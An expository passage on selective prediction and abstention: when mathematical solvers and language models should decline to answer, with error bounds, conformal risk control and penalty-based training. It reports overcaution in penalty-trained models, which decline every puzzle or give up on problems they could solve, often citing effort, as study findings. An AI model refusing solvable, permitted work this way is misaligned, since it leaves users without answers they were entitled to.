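Del and colleagues had a model reread its full working on mathematics problems and then state its confidence as a number. The best of three prompts, which told the model to check the validity of each step, reached an AUROC of 0.738, barely above the 0.732 from simply asking for a number alongside the answer. Drawing a second sample and combining agreement between the samples with stated confidence took about as much computation as the rereading and reached 0.842. A model can also write its check as code and run it, rather than only giving a verdict.

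### Predicting failure from the problem

For some mathematical tasks, one number computed from the problem predicts most failures. Charton (2022), in *What is my math transformer doing?*, trained a transformer to invert $5\times5$ matrices. The inverse of a matrix $M$ is the matrix $P$ for which $PM$ is the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The model's answer $P$ counted as right if $PM$ was within 5% of $I$.

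The transformer passed this test on 89.0% of 50,000 matrices, yet 98.2% of its outputs were within 5% of the true inverse. A small example explains how an answer can be close and still fail:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 100 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 100 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries of $P$ differ from those of the true inverse by 1 out of a total of 101, or about 1%. But $PM$ has a 2 where $I$ has a 1, which is an error of 1 out of a total of 2, or 50%. This can happen when $M$ stretches some directions far more than others. The condition number measures this imbalance as the largest stretch divided by the smallest, here $1/0.01 = 100$.

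The matrices that the transformer inverted correctly had an average condition number of 15.8, compared with 640.5 for its failures. Charton predicted success whenever the condition number was below 62, and this was right in 98.0% of cases. The rule accepted 99.0% of the matrices that the transformer got right and rejected 89.8% of those it got wrong. A solver that applied the rule first would answer 89% of the problems, without running the transformer on the rest, and lower the share of wrong answers from 11% to about 1.3%. His earlier *Linear algebra with transformers* (2021) found the same pattern, with 98% of failures at condition numbers above 51.5.

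The rule works only while the problems resemble the training data. In another experiment, Charton trained a network on symmetric matrices from one random distribution. It inverted 81% of new matrices from that distribution but only 18% of those from a second distribution, even though the second group typically had lower condition numbers. About 90% of the second group had condition numbers below 39, so a cut-off of 62 would have accepted nearly all of them, and most of the answers would have been wrong.

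Charton also predicted failures from the transformer's answers. To diagonalize a symmetric matrix, a solver must find its eigenvalues and a matrix $H$ whose columns are perpendicular and of length 1. Any such $H$ has condition number 1. The transformer was right on 92.0% of these problems, and testing whether the condition number of its $H$ was below 1.045 separated successes from failures in 99.3% of cases. This is a partial check of the answer, because every correct answer must pass it. He notes that such rules have little practical value in linear algebra, where a few matrix multiplications check the answer directly.

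He concludes that mathematical transformers stay "roughly right" when they fail. That fits his results on matrices, but the neural integrator gave the integral of $-104$ as an expression equal to $-48x - 625$, when the correct answer is $-104x$ plus a constant. Integration also has no known counterpart to the condition number, so a predictor has to learn the pattern of failures from examples.

In *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines*, Barket, England and colleagues (2024) trained a separate transformer for each of Maple's integration methods to predict, from the integrand alone, whether the method would succeed. They labelled the data by running every method on each integrand and recording which ones succeeded, then used 1.5 million examples for training and 60,000 for testing. For seven methods that Maple always tries when it reaches them, the predictions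 were right 93% to 98% of the time.

Four other methods already had guards, which are short hand-written tests of whether a method is worth trying. In the table, precision is the share of success predictions that were correct.

| Method | Accuracy, transformer | Accuracy, guard | Precision, transformer | Precision, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager | 98.2% | 67.6% | 92.2% | 15.9% |
| MeijerG | 96.8% | 88.7% | 89.6% | 57.8% |
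| PseudoElliptic | 99.3% | 62.6% | 62.9% | 2.0% |
| Gosper | 94.0% | 92.5% | 92.1% | 80.2% |

The transformer's accuracy for PseudoElliptic is misleading. That method succeeds on fewer than 1% of the integrands, so a rule that always predicted failure would also be about 99% accurate. When the transformer predicted success, it was wrong more than a third of the time. The guards are also far faster than the transformer, taking about a millionth of a second rather than 0.09 seconds. When some of the guards reject a method, they also prove that it can't work.

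The data contained only integrands with known integrals, so the transformers learned to predict which method would succeed on a solvable problem. They had no examples for learning to recognize when no integral exists.

In 2025, Barket and colleagues added a second stage that ranks the methods by the expected size of their output. It is trained on pairs of methods that both succeeded, with a penalty for ranking the one with the larger output first. It picked the method with the smallest output on almost 90% of held-out problems, but on only 73% of the 13,040 problems from Maple's own test suite, or 80% if outputs within 10% of the smallest size also count. A learned predictor can therefore lose accuracy on unfamiliar problems, as a learned solver does.

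A predictor for the neural integrator could be built the same way, using SymPy to check which integrals the network gets right. But it would need more detailed input than the 2025 system, which replaces every two-digit number with a single placeholder because the exact value rarely affects which Maple method is best. With that placeholder, the predictor could not distinguish $26x^{42}$ from $53x^{42}$, even though the neural integrator solves only the first.

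## How is the threshold for declining chosen, and what can be guaranteed?

A score that ranks answers well doesn't settle where to put the cut-off. That depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Let a right answer score 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, where $L$ is the penalty that the earlier examples called $c$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then scores on average

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\,L = p\,(1+L) - L.$$

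A refusal scores 0, so the solver should answer only if this average is above 0, which means

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The cut-off is 0 when wrong answers carry no penalty, and it rises to 0.5 for $L=1$, 0.9 for $L=9$ and 0.99 for $L=99$.

Statisticians call this Chow's rule. Chow (1957) studied machines that read characters, and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings to find the best system. Later authors usually count losses instead. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) assigns a loss of 1 to an error and a smaller loss to a refusal, which may vary from input to input. If the loss for a refusal is $d$, the solver should answer when $1-p < d$. This is the same rule with $d = 1/(1+L)$, so a penalty of 9 makes a refusal one tenth as bad as an error.

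### An example with three bands of problems

In this invented example, a solver's confidence score sorts 1,000 problems into three bands. The solver correctly answers 495 of the 500 problems in band A (99%), 170 of the 200 in band B (85%), and 35 of the 300 in band C (about 12%).

| Bands answered | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Score, $L=1$ | Score, $L=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
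| A | 495 | 5 | 50% | 1% | 490 | **450** |
| A and B | 665 | 35 | 70% | 5% | **630** | 350 |
| A, B and C | 700 | 300 | 100% | 30% | 400 | −2,000 |

The best choice is to answer both A and B when $L=1$, but only A when $L=9$, where the cut-off is 90%. The cut-off applies to each answer separately, so B is excluded even though 95% of the answers in A and B together are right. Answers in band B are right only 85% of the time, and including them would gain 170 points but lose 270.

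The same comparison can be made by counting the errors avoided per refusal. Declining band B removes 30 errors and adds 200 refusals, or 0.15 errors per refusal. A refusal is worthwhile if it removes more than $1/(1+L)$ errors on average. Declining band B is therefore worthwhile for $L=9$, where the threshold is 0.1, but not for $L=1$, where it is 0.5. In the general version, which Chow proved in 1970, the slope of the curve of errors against refusals equals the error probability at which the best system starts to decline (*Cost of postselection in decision theory*, 2015).

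The solver doesn't need an exact probability for every answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that if the cut-off is 0.8, it makes no difference whether $p$ is 0.88 or 0.96. But errors near the cut-off matter. If every answer in band B were given a score of 0.95, a designer applying the rule with $L=9$ would release all 200 and lose 100 points. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class of data.

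Separate cut-offs also make sense when some mistakes are worse than others. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, assume that wrongly supporting a scientific claim is worse than wrongly refuting one. Mistakes can also differ in severity for an integrator that can report that no elementary integral exists. If that report is false, it may stop the user from looking further, whereas the user can check a wrong formula by differentiating it. If the penalty is 19 for the false report and 9 for the wrong formula, the cut-offs are 0.95 and 0.90.

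### Stopping partway through an answer

A language model that writes out its reasoning can apply Chow's rule before it finishes. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, give a right answer a reward of 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal $r$. Adding $L$ to every score in the earlier scheme and dividing by $1+L$ gives these same rewards, with $r = L/(1+L)$. At each token, a small network uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability that the final answer will be right. The model stops and declines when the estimate falls below $r$.

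Davidov and colleagues prove that, with exact probabilities, this rule never does worse on average than always answering, but it can still stop too early. Suppose $r$ is 0.5 and the current probability of success is 0.45, but the next step will show for certain whether the attempt succeeds. Stopping now yields 0.5, while waiting one step yields 1 with probability 0.45 and 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.725.

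The method was tested on olympiad mathematics problems with two small models from 2024, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5. Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When the method declined 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods tested. The figures for Qwen2.5 were 43% when it answered everything, 91% with the method and 75% with the best alternative.

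These improvements are large, but at some penalties a solver still isn't worth using. Out of 1,000 problems, Phi-3 would give 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones. With $L=9$ that scores −260, so declining everything would be better. Qwen2.5 would score 10. Developers can also use such rewards to train a model to make this trade-off itself.

### The risk-coverage curve

Often nobody can assign a value to $L$. A designer can then choose a cut-off from a plot of selective risk against coverage, called the risk-coverage curve. The three bands give three points on the curve, and releasing a random fraction of a band's answers gives the rest. At 60% coverage, for example, the solver answers all of band A and half of band B, with an expected 5 + 15 = 20 errors among 600 answers.

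| Coverage | Up to 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 1% | 3.3% | 5% | 15.4% | 23.5% | 30% |

The curve stays at 1% up to 50% coverage, rises gradually to 5% at 70% coverage, and then climbs steeply to 30%.

The curve can show which of two scores works better for the same solver. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared two scores for image classifiers: the largest output probability, and the variation in the output when parts of the network are switched off at random. The curves nearly coincided on two smaller image collections. On the much larger ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the output probability and more than 20% with the other score.

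Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage:

$$\text{area} = \int_0^1 r(k)\,dk,$$

where $r(k)$ is the selective risk at coverage $k$. Lower is better. The area in the example is about 0.068. A score that ranked answers at random would give a flat curve at 30% and an area of 0.30. Even a perfect score would have an area of 0.050, because 300 of the 1,000 answers are wrong and some of them must come in once coverage passes 70%. The area therefore depends on the solver's accuracy as well as on the quality of the score.

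It also gives weight to cut-offs that nobody would use. About 83% of the area in the example comes from coverages above 70%, where a designer would operate only if $L$ were below about 0.13. Another score might have a risk of 2% at every coverage up to 70%, and the same 30% risk as the first when the solver answers everything. Its area would be 0.067, almost the same as the first score's. But a user who can tolerate a risk of only 1% would get half the problems answered with the first score and none with the second.

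### What a held-out sample can guarantee

In practice, a designer has to estimate the risk by running the solver on held-out problems with known answers, and a lucky sample can make the solver look better than it is. The Clopper-Pearson interval allows for this. If $k$ of $n$ accepted answers are wrong, its upper limit $b$ solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate is $b$. If the true rate were higher than $b$, this probability would be less than $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound has 95% confidence, meaning that the true rate exceeds it for at most 5% of samples.

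If none of the accepted answers is wrong, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = \delta$, so $b = 1-\delta^{1/n}$. For 300 accepted answers at 95% confidence, $b = 1 - 0.05^{1/300}$, or 0.99%. At this confidence level, $b$ is approximately $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three.

| Accepted answers | Errors | Observed risk | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 9.5% |
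| 300 | 0 | 0% | 0.99% |
| 500 | 5 | 1% | 2.1% |
| 700 | 35 | 5% | 6.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.10% |

Five errors in 500, as in band A, therefore do not guarantee a risk of at most 1%. Certifying that limit takes 299 accepted answers if none are wrong, or 473 if one is. A solver with 50% coverage needs about twice as many held-out problems, because it answers only about half of them.

The formula assumes that the problems are independent draws from the population the solver will face. If 300 integrals consist of ten variants of each of 30 templates, and the solver tends to get all ten variants right or all ten wrong, the sample may provide little more information than 30 independent problems. The known answers and the grading also have to be correct. If the grader accepts half the wrong answers, a solver that makes 35 errors in 700 answers will appear to make about 17 or 18. The same formula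 can bound how often a checker accepts wrong answers.

### Correcting for the number of cut-offs tried

A designer who tries many cut-offs on one sample and keeps the best will tend to pick one that did well partly by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of cut-offs tried. With 20 cut-offs, each test uses $\delta = 0.0025$, and the upper limit on the error rate after 300 answers without an error rises from 0.99% to 2.0%.

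Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to reduce the number of tests. The search sorts $m$ held-out problems by confidence and tests the cut-off in the middle. If the upper limit on the risk is below the target, it tries a lower cut-off to gain coverage; otherwise it tries a higher one. This takes about $\log_2 m$ tests, or 10 for 1,000 problems. With 10 tests, 300 answers without an error give an upper limit of 1.75% at 95% confidence.

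They tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that classified 93.5% of them correctly. They used about 5,000 images to choose the cut-off and another 5,000 to test it, with $\delta$ set to 0.001.

| Target risk | Coverage on test images | Risk on test images | Reported upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 0.99% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% | 1.99% |
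| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% | 4.91% |

The measured risk stayed below the target each time, but the reported limits are lower than the formula gives. At the 1% target, the network accepted about 3,910 of the images used to choose the cut-off and got about 31 of them wrong. For these counts, the formula gives a limit at 99.9% confidence of about 1.3% for a single cut-off, and about 1.5% after correction for the 13 tests that 5,000 images require. The experiment is better evidence for the trade-off between risk and coverage than for the stated confidence.

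The proof sketch also assumes that each cut-off is fixed in advance, but the search picks later cut-offs using earlier results from the same sample. A designer can avoid this by choosing the cut-off on one sample and testing it once on another, which requires more labelled problems but no correction.

### Conformal risk control

Salem and colleagues credit Angelopoulos and colleagues with another way to choose the cut-off, called conformal risk control. In its original form, the method bounds an average. Suppose that at some cut-off the solver delivers $W$ wrong answers on $n$ calibration problems, the held-out problems used to set the cut-off. The designer picks the lowest cut-off at which

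$$\frac{W+1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

and the probability that the next problem receives a wrong answer is then at most $\alpha$.

This is because adding the new problem to the sample gives $n+1$ problems, of which at most $W+1$ receive a wrong answer. If the new problem is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, the probability that it receives a wrong answer is at most $(W+1)/(n+1)$. The argument still works when the designer chooses the cut-off from the data, because raising the cut-off can only remove wrong answers from the count.

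In the invented example, answering bands A and B gives $(35+1)/(1000+1)$, or 3.6%. This is lower than the 5% selective risk because it divides the errors by all the problems, including those the solver declined. It is also an average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can lead to a cut-off with a higher rate. Salem and colleagues use a version that tests selective risk with the Clopper-Pearson limit, aiming for a bound that holds with a chosen confidence.

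Both versions assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration problems and the new one are equally probable in any order. Problems drawn independently from one population satisfy this. The assumption doesn't require the solver to be accurate or the score to be calibrated, and a poor score only leads to more refusals.

### When the problems change

Exchangeability fails when users send a new kind of problem. If the invented example gains 100 unfamiliar problems, and all of them get high scores and wrong answers, band A then has 600 problems and 105 errors, a selective risk of 17.5%. With $L=9$, the score for answering band A falls from 450 to −450. Coverage rises only from 50% to 54.5%, so a designer who monitored coverage alone would probably not notice the extra errors.

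The example is extreme, but Lample and Charton's integrator has shown both parts of it. After training on one generator's problems, it failed on most of another's, and it was no less confident on exponential problems that it couldn't solve. More calibration problems of the old kind would only measure the old risk more precisely, but a few of the new kind would help. If the true risk in band A is 17.5%, 20 randomly chosen answers have about a 2% chance of containing no error.

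A change in the prompt can break a guarantee. Salem and colleagues set a cut-off for Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with a target risk of 10% on science questions. When they asked the model to reason step by step but kept the old cut-off, the risk rose to 20.3%. A new cut-off lowered the risk to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

Setting a new cut-off requires a minimum number of labelled problems. When Salem and colleagues moved a Llama model to a new set of questions and calibrated it on 25 of them, it answered nothing, because even 25 answers without an error give an upper limit on the error rate of 11.3%, above the 10% target. The model answered 27.7% of questions after calibration on 50 and 70.4% after calibration on 500.

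### Guarantees for each group of problems

The overall risk can also rise when only the mix of familiar problems changes. Suppose the solver answers bands A and B, and users now send 200 problems from A and 500 from B. The expected number of errors is 2 + 75 = 77, and the selective risk rises from 5% to 11%. If the designer held each band to the target separately, the overall risk would meet the target for any mix.

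Salem and colleagues tested this with three small open models and a pool of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. The target risk was 10% with 95% confidence. They set the cut-offs on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested them on a mix that was 50% hard and 17% easy. The table gives the share of 500 random trials in which the measured risk exceeded 10%.

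| Model | Source of difficulty labels | One cut-off | One per difficulty group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Its own score | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Another model's score | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Its own score | 32% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Another model's score | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Its own score | 15% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Another model's score | 39% | 7% |

The test is partly circular when the difficulty labels are based on a model's own score, because adding hard questions then means adding low-confidence ones. The results with another model's labels are therefore more convincing. Many of the violations must have been small, since the average risk for Qwen3-4B with one cut-off was 9.9% in the 47% case.

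When each group has its own 95% guarantee, the probability that all the guarantees hold at once can be lower than 95%. Salem and colleagues' full method corrects for this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of groups. It arranges the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top and the difficulty groups at the bottom. The method first checks a question against the cut-off for its difficulty group. If the question fails, it can still pass a broader group's cut-off, which the method sets using only the questions that the smaller groups left unanswered.

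They tested the full method without changing the mix of questions.

| Model | Coverage, one cut-off | Coverage, full method | Violations, one cut-off | Violations, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

Most of the full method's improvement came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues raised the single cut-off until its coverage matched the full method's, it protected the worst-off group about as well in nearly every comparison. They could match the coverage only because they had already run the full method, so the full method remains useful for finding a safe level.

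The single cut-off exceeded the target in 9% to 11% of trials, although the procedure was supposed to limit this to 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute the excess to a loose bound from a small calibration set, but a loose upper bound should produce fewer violations. A more likely cause is that the procedure tried 100 cut-offs without correcting for their number. Chance also affects the risk measured on each test half. The full method had no violations. By the rule of three, zero violations in 500 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%, but these trials reused the same questions, so they provide less information than 500 fresh samples.

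On MMLU-Pro, a harder test, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B got more than 56% of the questions wrong, and no useful cut-off met the 10% target. Guarantees for each group also need a lot of data. To certify a risk of at most 1% in five groups at once with 95% confidence, a designer needs 459 error-free accepted answers in each group, or 2,295 in total.

### Answering without any errors

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked whether a learner could answer some problems with no risk of error. They considered yes-or-no questions with noise-free labels, meaning that a fixed rule determines every correct answer. The learner isn't given the rule, but it has a list of candidates that includes it. It discards every candidate that disagrees with the training examples and answers only when all the remaining candidates agree. The right rule is never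 discarded, so a unanimous answer must be correct.

For example, suppose a rule accepts every whole number from 1 to some unknown limit and rejects the rest up to 100. The learner sees that 40 is accepted and 60 is rejected, so the limit is between 40 and 59. It can answer safely for 1 to 40 and for 60 to 100, and it declines the 19 numbers in between. If it then learns that 50 is accepted, it declines only the nine numbers from 51 to 59.

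El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that coverage grows with the number of training examples $m$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \frac{1}{m}\left(N\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate rules or the number of possible inputs, whichever is smaller. With $N=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, the guaranteed coverage is 92.8% for 1,000 examples and 99.3% for 10,000. No other strategy that ensures zero risk can cover more.

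This guarantee against errors doesn't depend on exchangeability. If users send different problems, the learner may decline more often, but it still makes no mistakes as long as the rule stays the same.

Mathematics meets the noise-free condition unusually well, because whether a formula is an integral of a given function is a fixed fact. Whether a particular solver will succeed on a problem is also fixed if the solver always returns the same output. Success becomes noisy if the solver samples its answers at random, and it is effectively noisy for a predictor that isn't given the exact numbers in the problem.

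The other conditions are much harder to meet. Usually, nobody can show that the rules a neural network can represent include the correct one. The formula also guarantees no coverage, because a network with a million 16-bit parameters has up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ candidate settings and the number of possible integrands has no limit. For infinite classes, El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a case in which an error-free learner must decline everything, even though the rules are straight lines dividing a plane. They did obtain useful coverage for such rules when the data come from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions.

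The learner also has to check whether all the remaining candidates agree. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an efficient test for straight lines. A designer can train several neural networks and require them to agree, but this examines only a few candidates and doesn't rule out a shared mistake.

In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv drop the noise-free assumption and accept a weaker guarantee. Their learner gives the same answer as the best candidate on every problem it answers, and it declines a smaller share of problems as the training data grow. Its answers can still be wrong wherever the best candidate is wrong.

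## Can language models be trained to decline?

The cut-offs in the previous section are applied to a model after training. A developer can instead train the model to answer "I don't know". Language models learn much of their mathematics by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program rewards each attempt by comparing its final answer with the known one, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more probable. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

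Because that reward has no penalty for wrong answers, even a guess with one chance in a thousand of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal, as it would under any such scoring rule.

Training usually compares attempts at the same problem. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a common rule that takes the reward $R_i$ of an attempt and subtracts the average reward of the other attempts:

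$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

Training makes an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model answers correctly in two of eight attempts, answers wrongly in five and declines in one.

| Attempt | $A_i$, right answers rewarded | $A_i$, wrong answers also cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.86 | 1.57 |
| Declined | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Wrong | −0.29 | −0.71 |

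With the usual reward, training discourages the refusal as much as a wrong answer. A penalty of 1 for wrong answers reverses this, but only if the model declines in some of its attempts. If all eight attempts give an answer and $k$ are right, then with a penalty of $L$ the right ones get $(8-k)(1+L)/7$ and the wrong ones get $-k(1+L)/7$. Raising $L$ multiplies both by the same factor, so it does not encourage the model to decline. Terven and colleagues note a similar problem with their scoring. Developers therefore usually tell the model in the prompt that it may decline.

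### Warning a model about the penalty

A warning in the prompt would take fewer resources than new training. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested such warnings on 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1. They told each model that a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and asked it to maximize its expected score.

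On GSM8K's school word problems, the models almost never declined, whatever the penalty. On 1,273 medical exam questions, none ever declined, although they got between 6% and 36% wrong. With a penalty of 100 for each wrong answer, a model that gets 6% wrong scores $0.94 - 6 = -5.06$ per question, while a model that declines every question scores 0.

The graduate science questions of GPQA were an exception. GPT-4o declined 4.9% of them without a stated penalty and 20.8% with a penalty of 100. DeepSeek's chat model went from 1.6% to 10.9%. These increases are far too small, since a penalty of 100 justifies answering only above 99% confidence and even the most accurate model got about a quarter of the questions wrong. Still, they count against Mohamadi and colleagues' conclusion that prompts cannot override training, at least for some models on questions they often got wrong. Newer models may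 respond differently.

One of their examples of a model ignoring its own doubts is less clear than it looks. In a GSM8K problem, Adrien earned \$40,000, which was 30% more than Lylah, and his salary then rose by 40%. The question asks for their new total. DeepSeek's chat model noted that the problem didn't clearly state Lylah's increase, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, and then answered 99,076.92. Mohamadi and colleagues counted this as wrong. But it is exactly the total if both salaries rose by 40%:

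$$1.4 \times \left(40{,}000 + \frac{40{,}000}{1.3}\right) \approx 99{,}076.92.$$

The model may have been right to doubt the wording, and the answer key may be at fault.

### Training with a penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues then added the penalty to the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earns 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. A model with an accurate estimate of its chance of success would maximize its expected reward by answering only when that chance exceeded $L/(1+L)$, the cut-off derived in the previous section.

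Mohamadi and colleagues first used logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver must work out from the islanders' statements who is which. The researchers trained six copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 puzzles with five to seven islanders, using a different penalty for each copy.

With no penalty, the model almost never declined and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With $L=1$, it solved 77.5% and declined 19.5%, which left 3% wrong or unreadable. With $L=10$, it declined about a third of the puzzles, and more than 99% of its answers were right.

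The copy with $L=20$ declined every puzzle. This was a failure of training, because the $L=10$ copy would have scored 0.559 per puzzle under the same penalty of 20, compared with 0 for declining. The $L=10$ copy nearly failed in the same way. After 80 training steps it declined 97% of the easier puzzles, but by step 300 it declined only about 10% of them, while still declining over 95% of the hard ones. A model that declines on every attempt may not recover, because all its rewards are then 0 and it can't learn from comparing attempts.

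The same method had a less pronounced effect on mathematics. Mohamadi and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested it on 2,538 other problems. The last two columns give the score per 100 problems with a penalty of 1 or 10 for each wrong answer.

| Training penalty | Right | Declined | Wrong | Selective risk | Score, cost 1 | Score, cost 10 |
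|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 77.0 | −25.9 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.7% | **81.4** | 25.1 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 79.7 | 25.3 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 6.0% | 76.6 | 29.5 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 4.2% | 60.1 | **35.4** |

The smallest penalty gave most of the benefit, removing 45% of the wrong answers while losing less than one percentage point of right ones. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 points of wrong answers but lost 19 points of right ones, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful.

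These figures probably overstate performance a little, because Mohamadi and colleagues used the same 2,538 problems to choose which stage of each training run to report. However, their grader also marked some right answers wrong because of notation, and these made up between 10% and 21% of the supposed errors, depending on the penalty.

The model trained without a penalty was given the problems that each penalized model mostly declined, to see whether the refusals were justified. It solved only 33.6% of the 154 problems that the $L=1$ model declined, compared with 88.5% of all problems. But it solved 75.2% of the 878 that the $L=10$ model declined, so about three quarters of those refusals may have been needless. Declining all 878 was still right under that penalty, because answering them would have scored $0.752 - 10 \times 0.246 = -1.71$ per problem.

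A penalty can't make a weak solver useful. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on medical multiple-choice questions without a penalty, it got only half of them right. With $L=5$ it answered 7% of the questions, and 87% of those answers were right. With $L=10$ it declined nearly every question.

The method also fixes the trade-off during training, so for now a developer who wants a different balance has to train another model. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one model for all penalties by drawing the penalty at random and stating it in the prompt. Its refusal rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 for separately trained models. It behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty.

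### Giving up partway, or passing the problem on

A model trained this way often declines before it has finished working. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 refusals on logic puzzles. In 59% of them, the model cited the effort, for example that the problem was taking too long. Only 14% followed from a contradiction or another dead end in the reasoning. In one case, the $L=10$ model followed the same steps as the model trained without a penalty but stopped just before the solution. The unpenalized model solved that puzzle on every attempt.

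The stopping method of Davidov and colleagues, described in the previous section, decides whether to refuse outside the model's training. It uses the reward $r$ for a refusal only as the cut-off for the estimated chance of success, so a designer can change $r$ without retraining the solver. Reinforced Hesitation trains the model to make the same judgement internally, where nobody can read or adjust the estimate.

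The best-known refusal on a hard mathematics problem was reported in July 2025, when OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and returned no answer to the sixth and hardest. This shows that a model can work at length on a problem far beyond it without presenting a false solution, but not how often that happens, since only one problem tested it. Even the five correct answers are compatible with a true error rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence, since $1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45$. Companies are also more likely to publicize a refusal than a confident mistake.

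A refusal is more useful if another solver can take over. *Capability Self-Assessment* (2026) trains a model to make that choice, so that it either solves a problem or delegates it. The best choice depends on how good the alternative is. If a stronger solver is right with probability $q$ and using it costs $k$ points, the first model should answer by itself only when

$$p > q - \frac{k}{1+L}.$$

With $q = 0.95$ and $k = 0.2$, this cut-off is 0.85 for $L=1$ and 0.93 for $L=9$. The corresponding cut-offs for answering rather than declining are 0.5 and 0.9, so a model should hand over many problems that it would otherwise attempt, particularly when the penalty is low.

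Mohamadi and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which a problem passes along a chain of models until one of them answers. The chain starts with the most cautious model, trained with $L=10$, and ends with the one trained without a penalty. On MATH it solved 90.0% of the problems and used 1.58 models on average. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the unpenalized model solved 91.1%, but needed ten times as many attempts. The chain reduced wrong answers only slightly, to 10.0% of problems from 11.4% for the unpenalized model alone. Leaving out the last model lowered this to 6.9%, about the same as the $L=1$ model alone.

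A user can undo some of the training by asking again. When Mohamadi and colleagues gave the $L=1$ model each logic puzzle repeatedly, stopping once it answered or after 64 tries, the share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Refusals fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and the share of wrong or unreadable answers rose from 3% to 7%.

### Problems that have no answer

A hard problem has an answer that the solver can't find, but an ill-posed problem has no answer, or no single one, for any solver. A problem published with *Soohak*, a 2026 benchmark, asks for $f(1)$, where $f$ is a polynomial with

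$$f(x+1) = 2f(x) - 5x \quad\text{and}\quad f(f(x)) = 25x + 30.$$

The first condition alone forces $f(x) = 5x+5$, so $f(1) = 10$, and this polynomial also satisfies the second condition. If the 30 were 31, no polynomial would satisfy both conditions, but a solver that stopped after the first one would still return 10. It might be highly confident, and every step of its working would be correct.

Penalties for wrong answers don't directly teach a model to notice when a question is flawed. Reinforced Hesitation assumes that every training problem has a known answer, so the model learns to decline when its answers often turn out wrong but gets no practice in looking for flaws in the question. Mohamadi and colleagues point to another method, Abstain-R1, which trains on questions that lack necessary information and rewards the model for declining and explaining what is missing.

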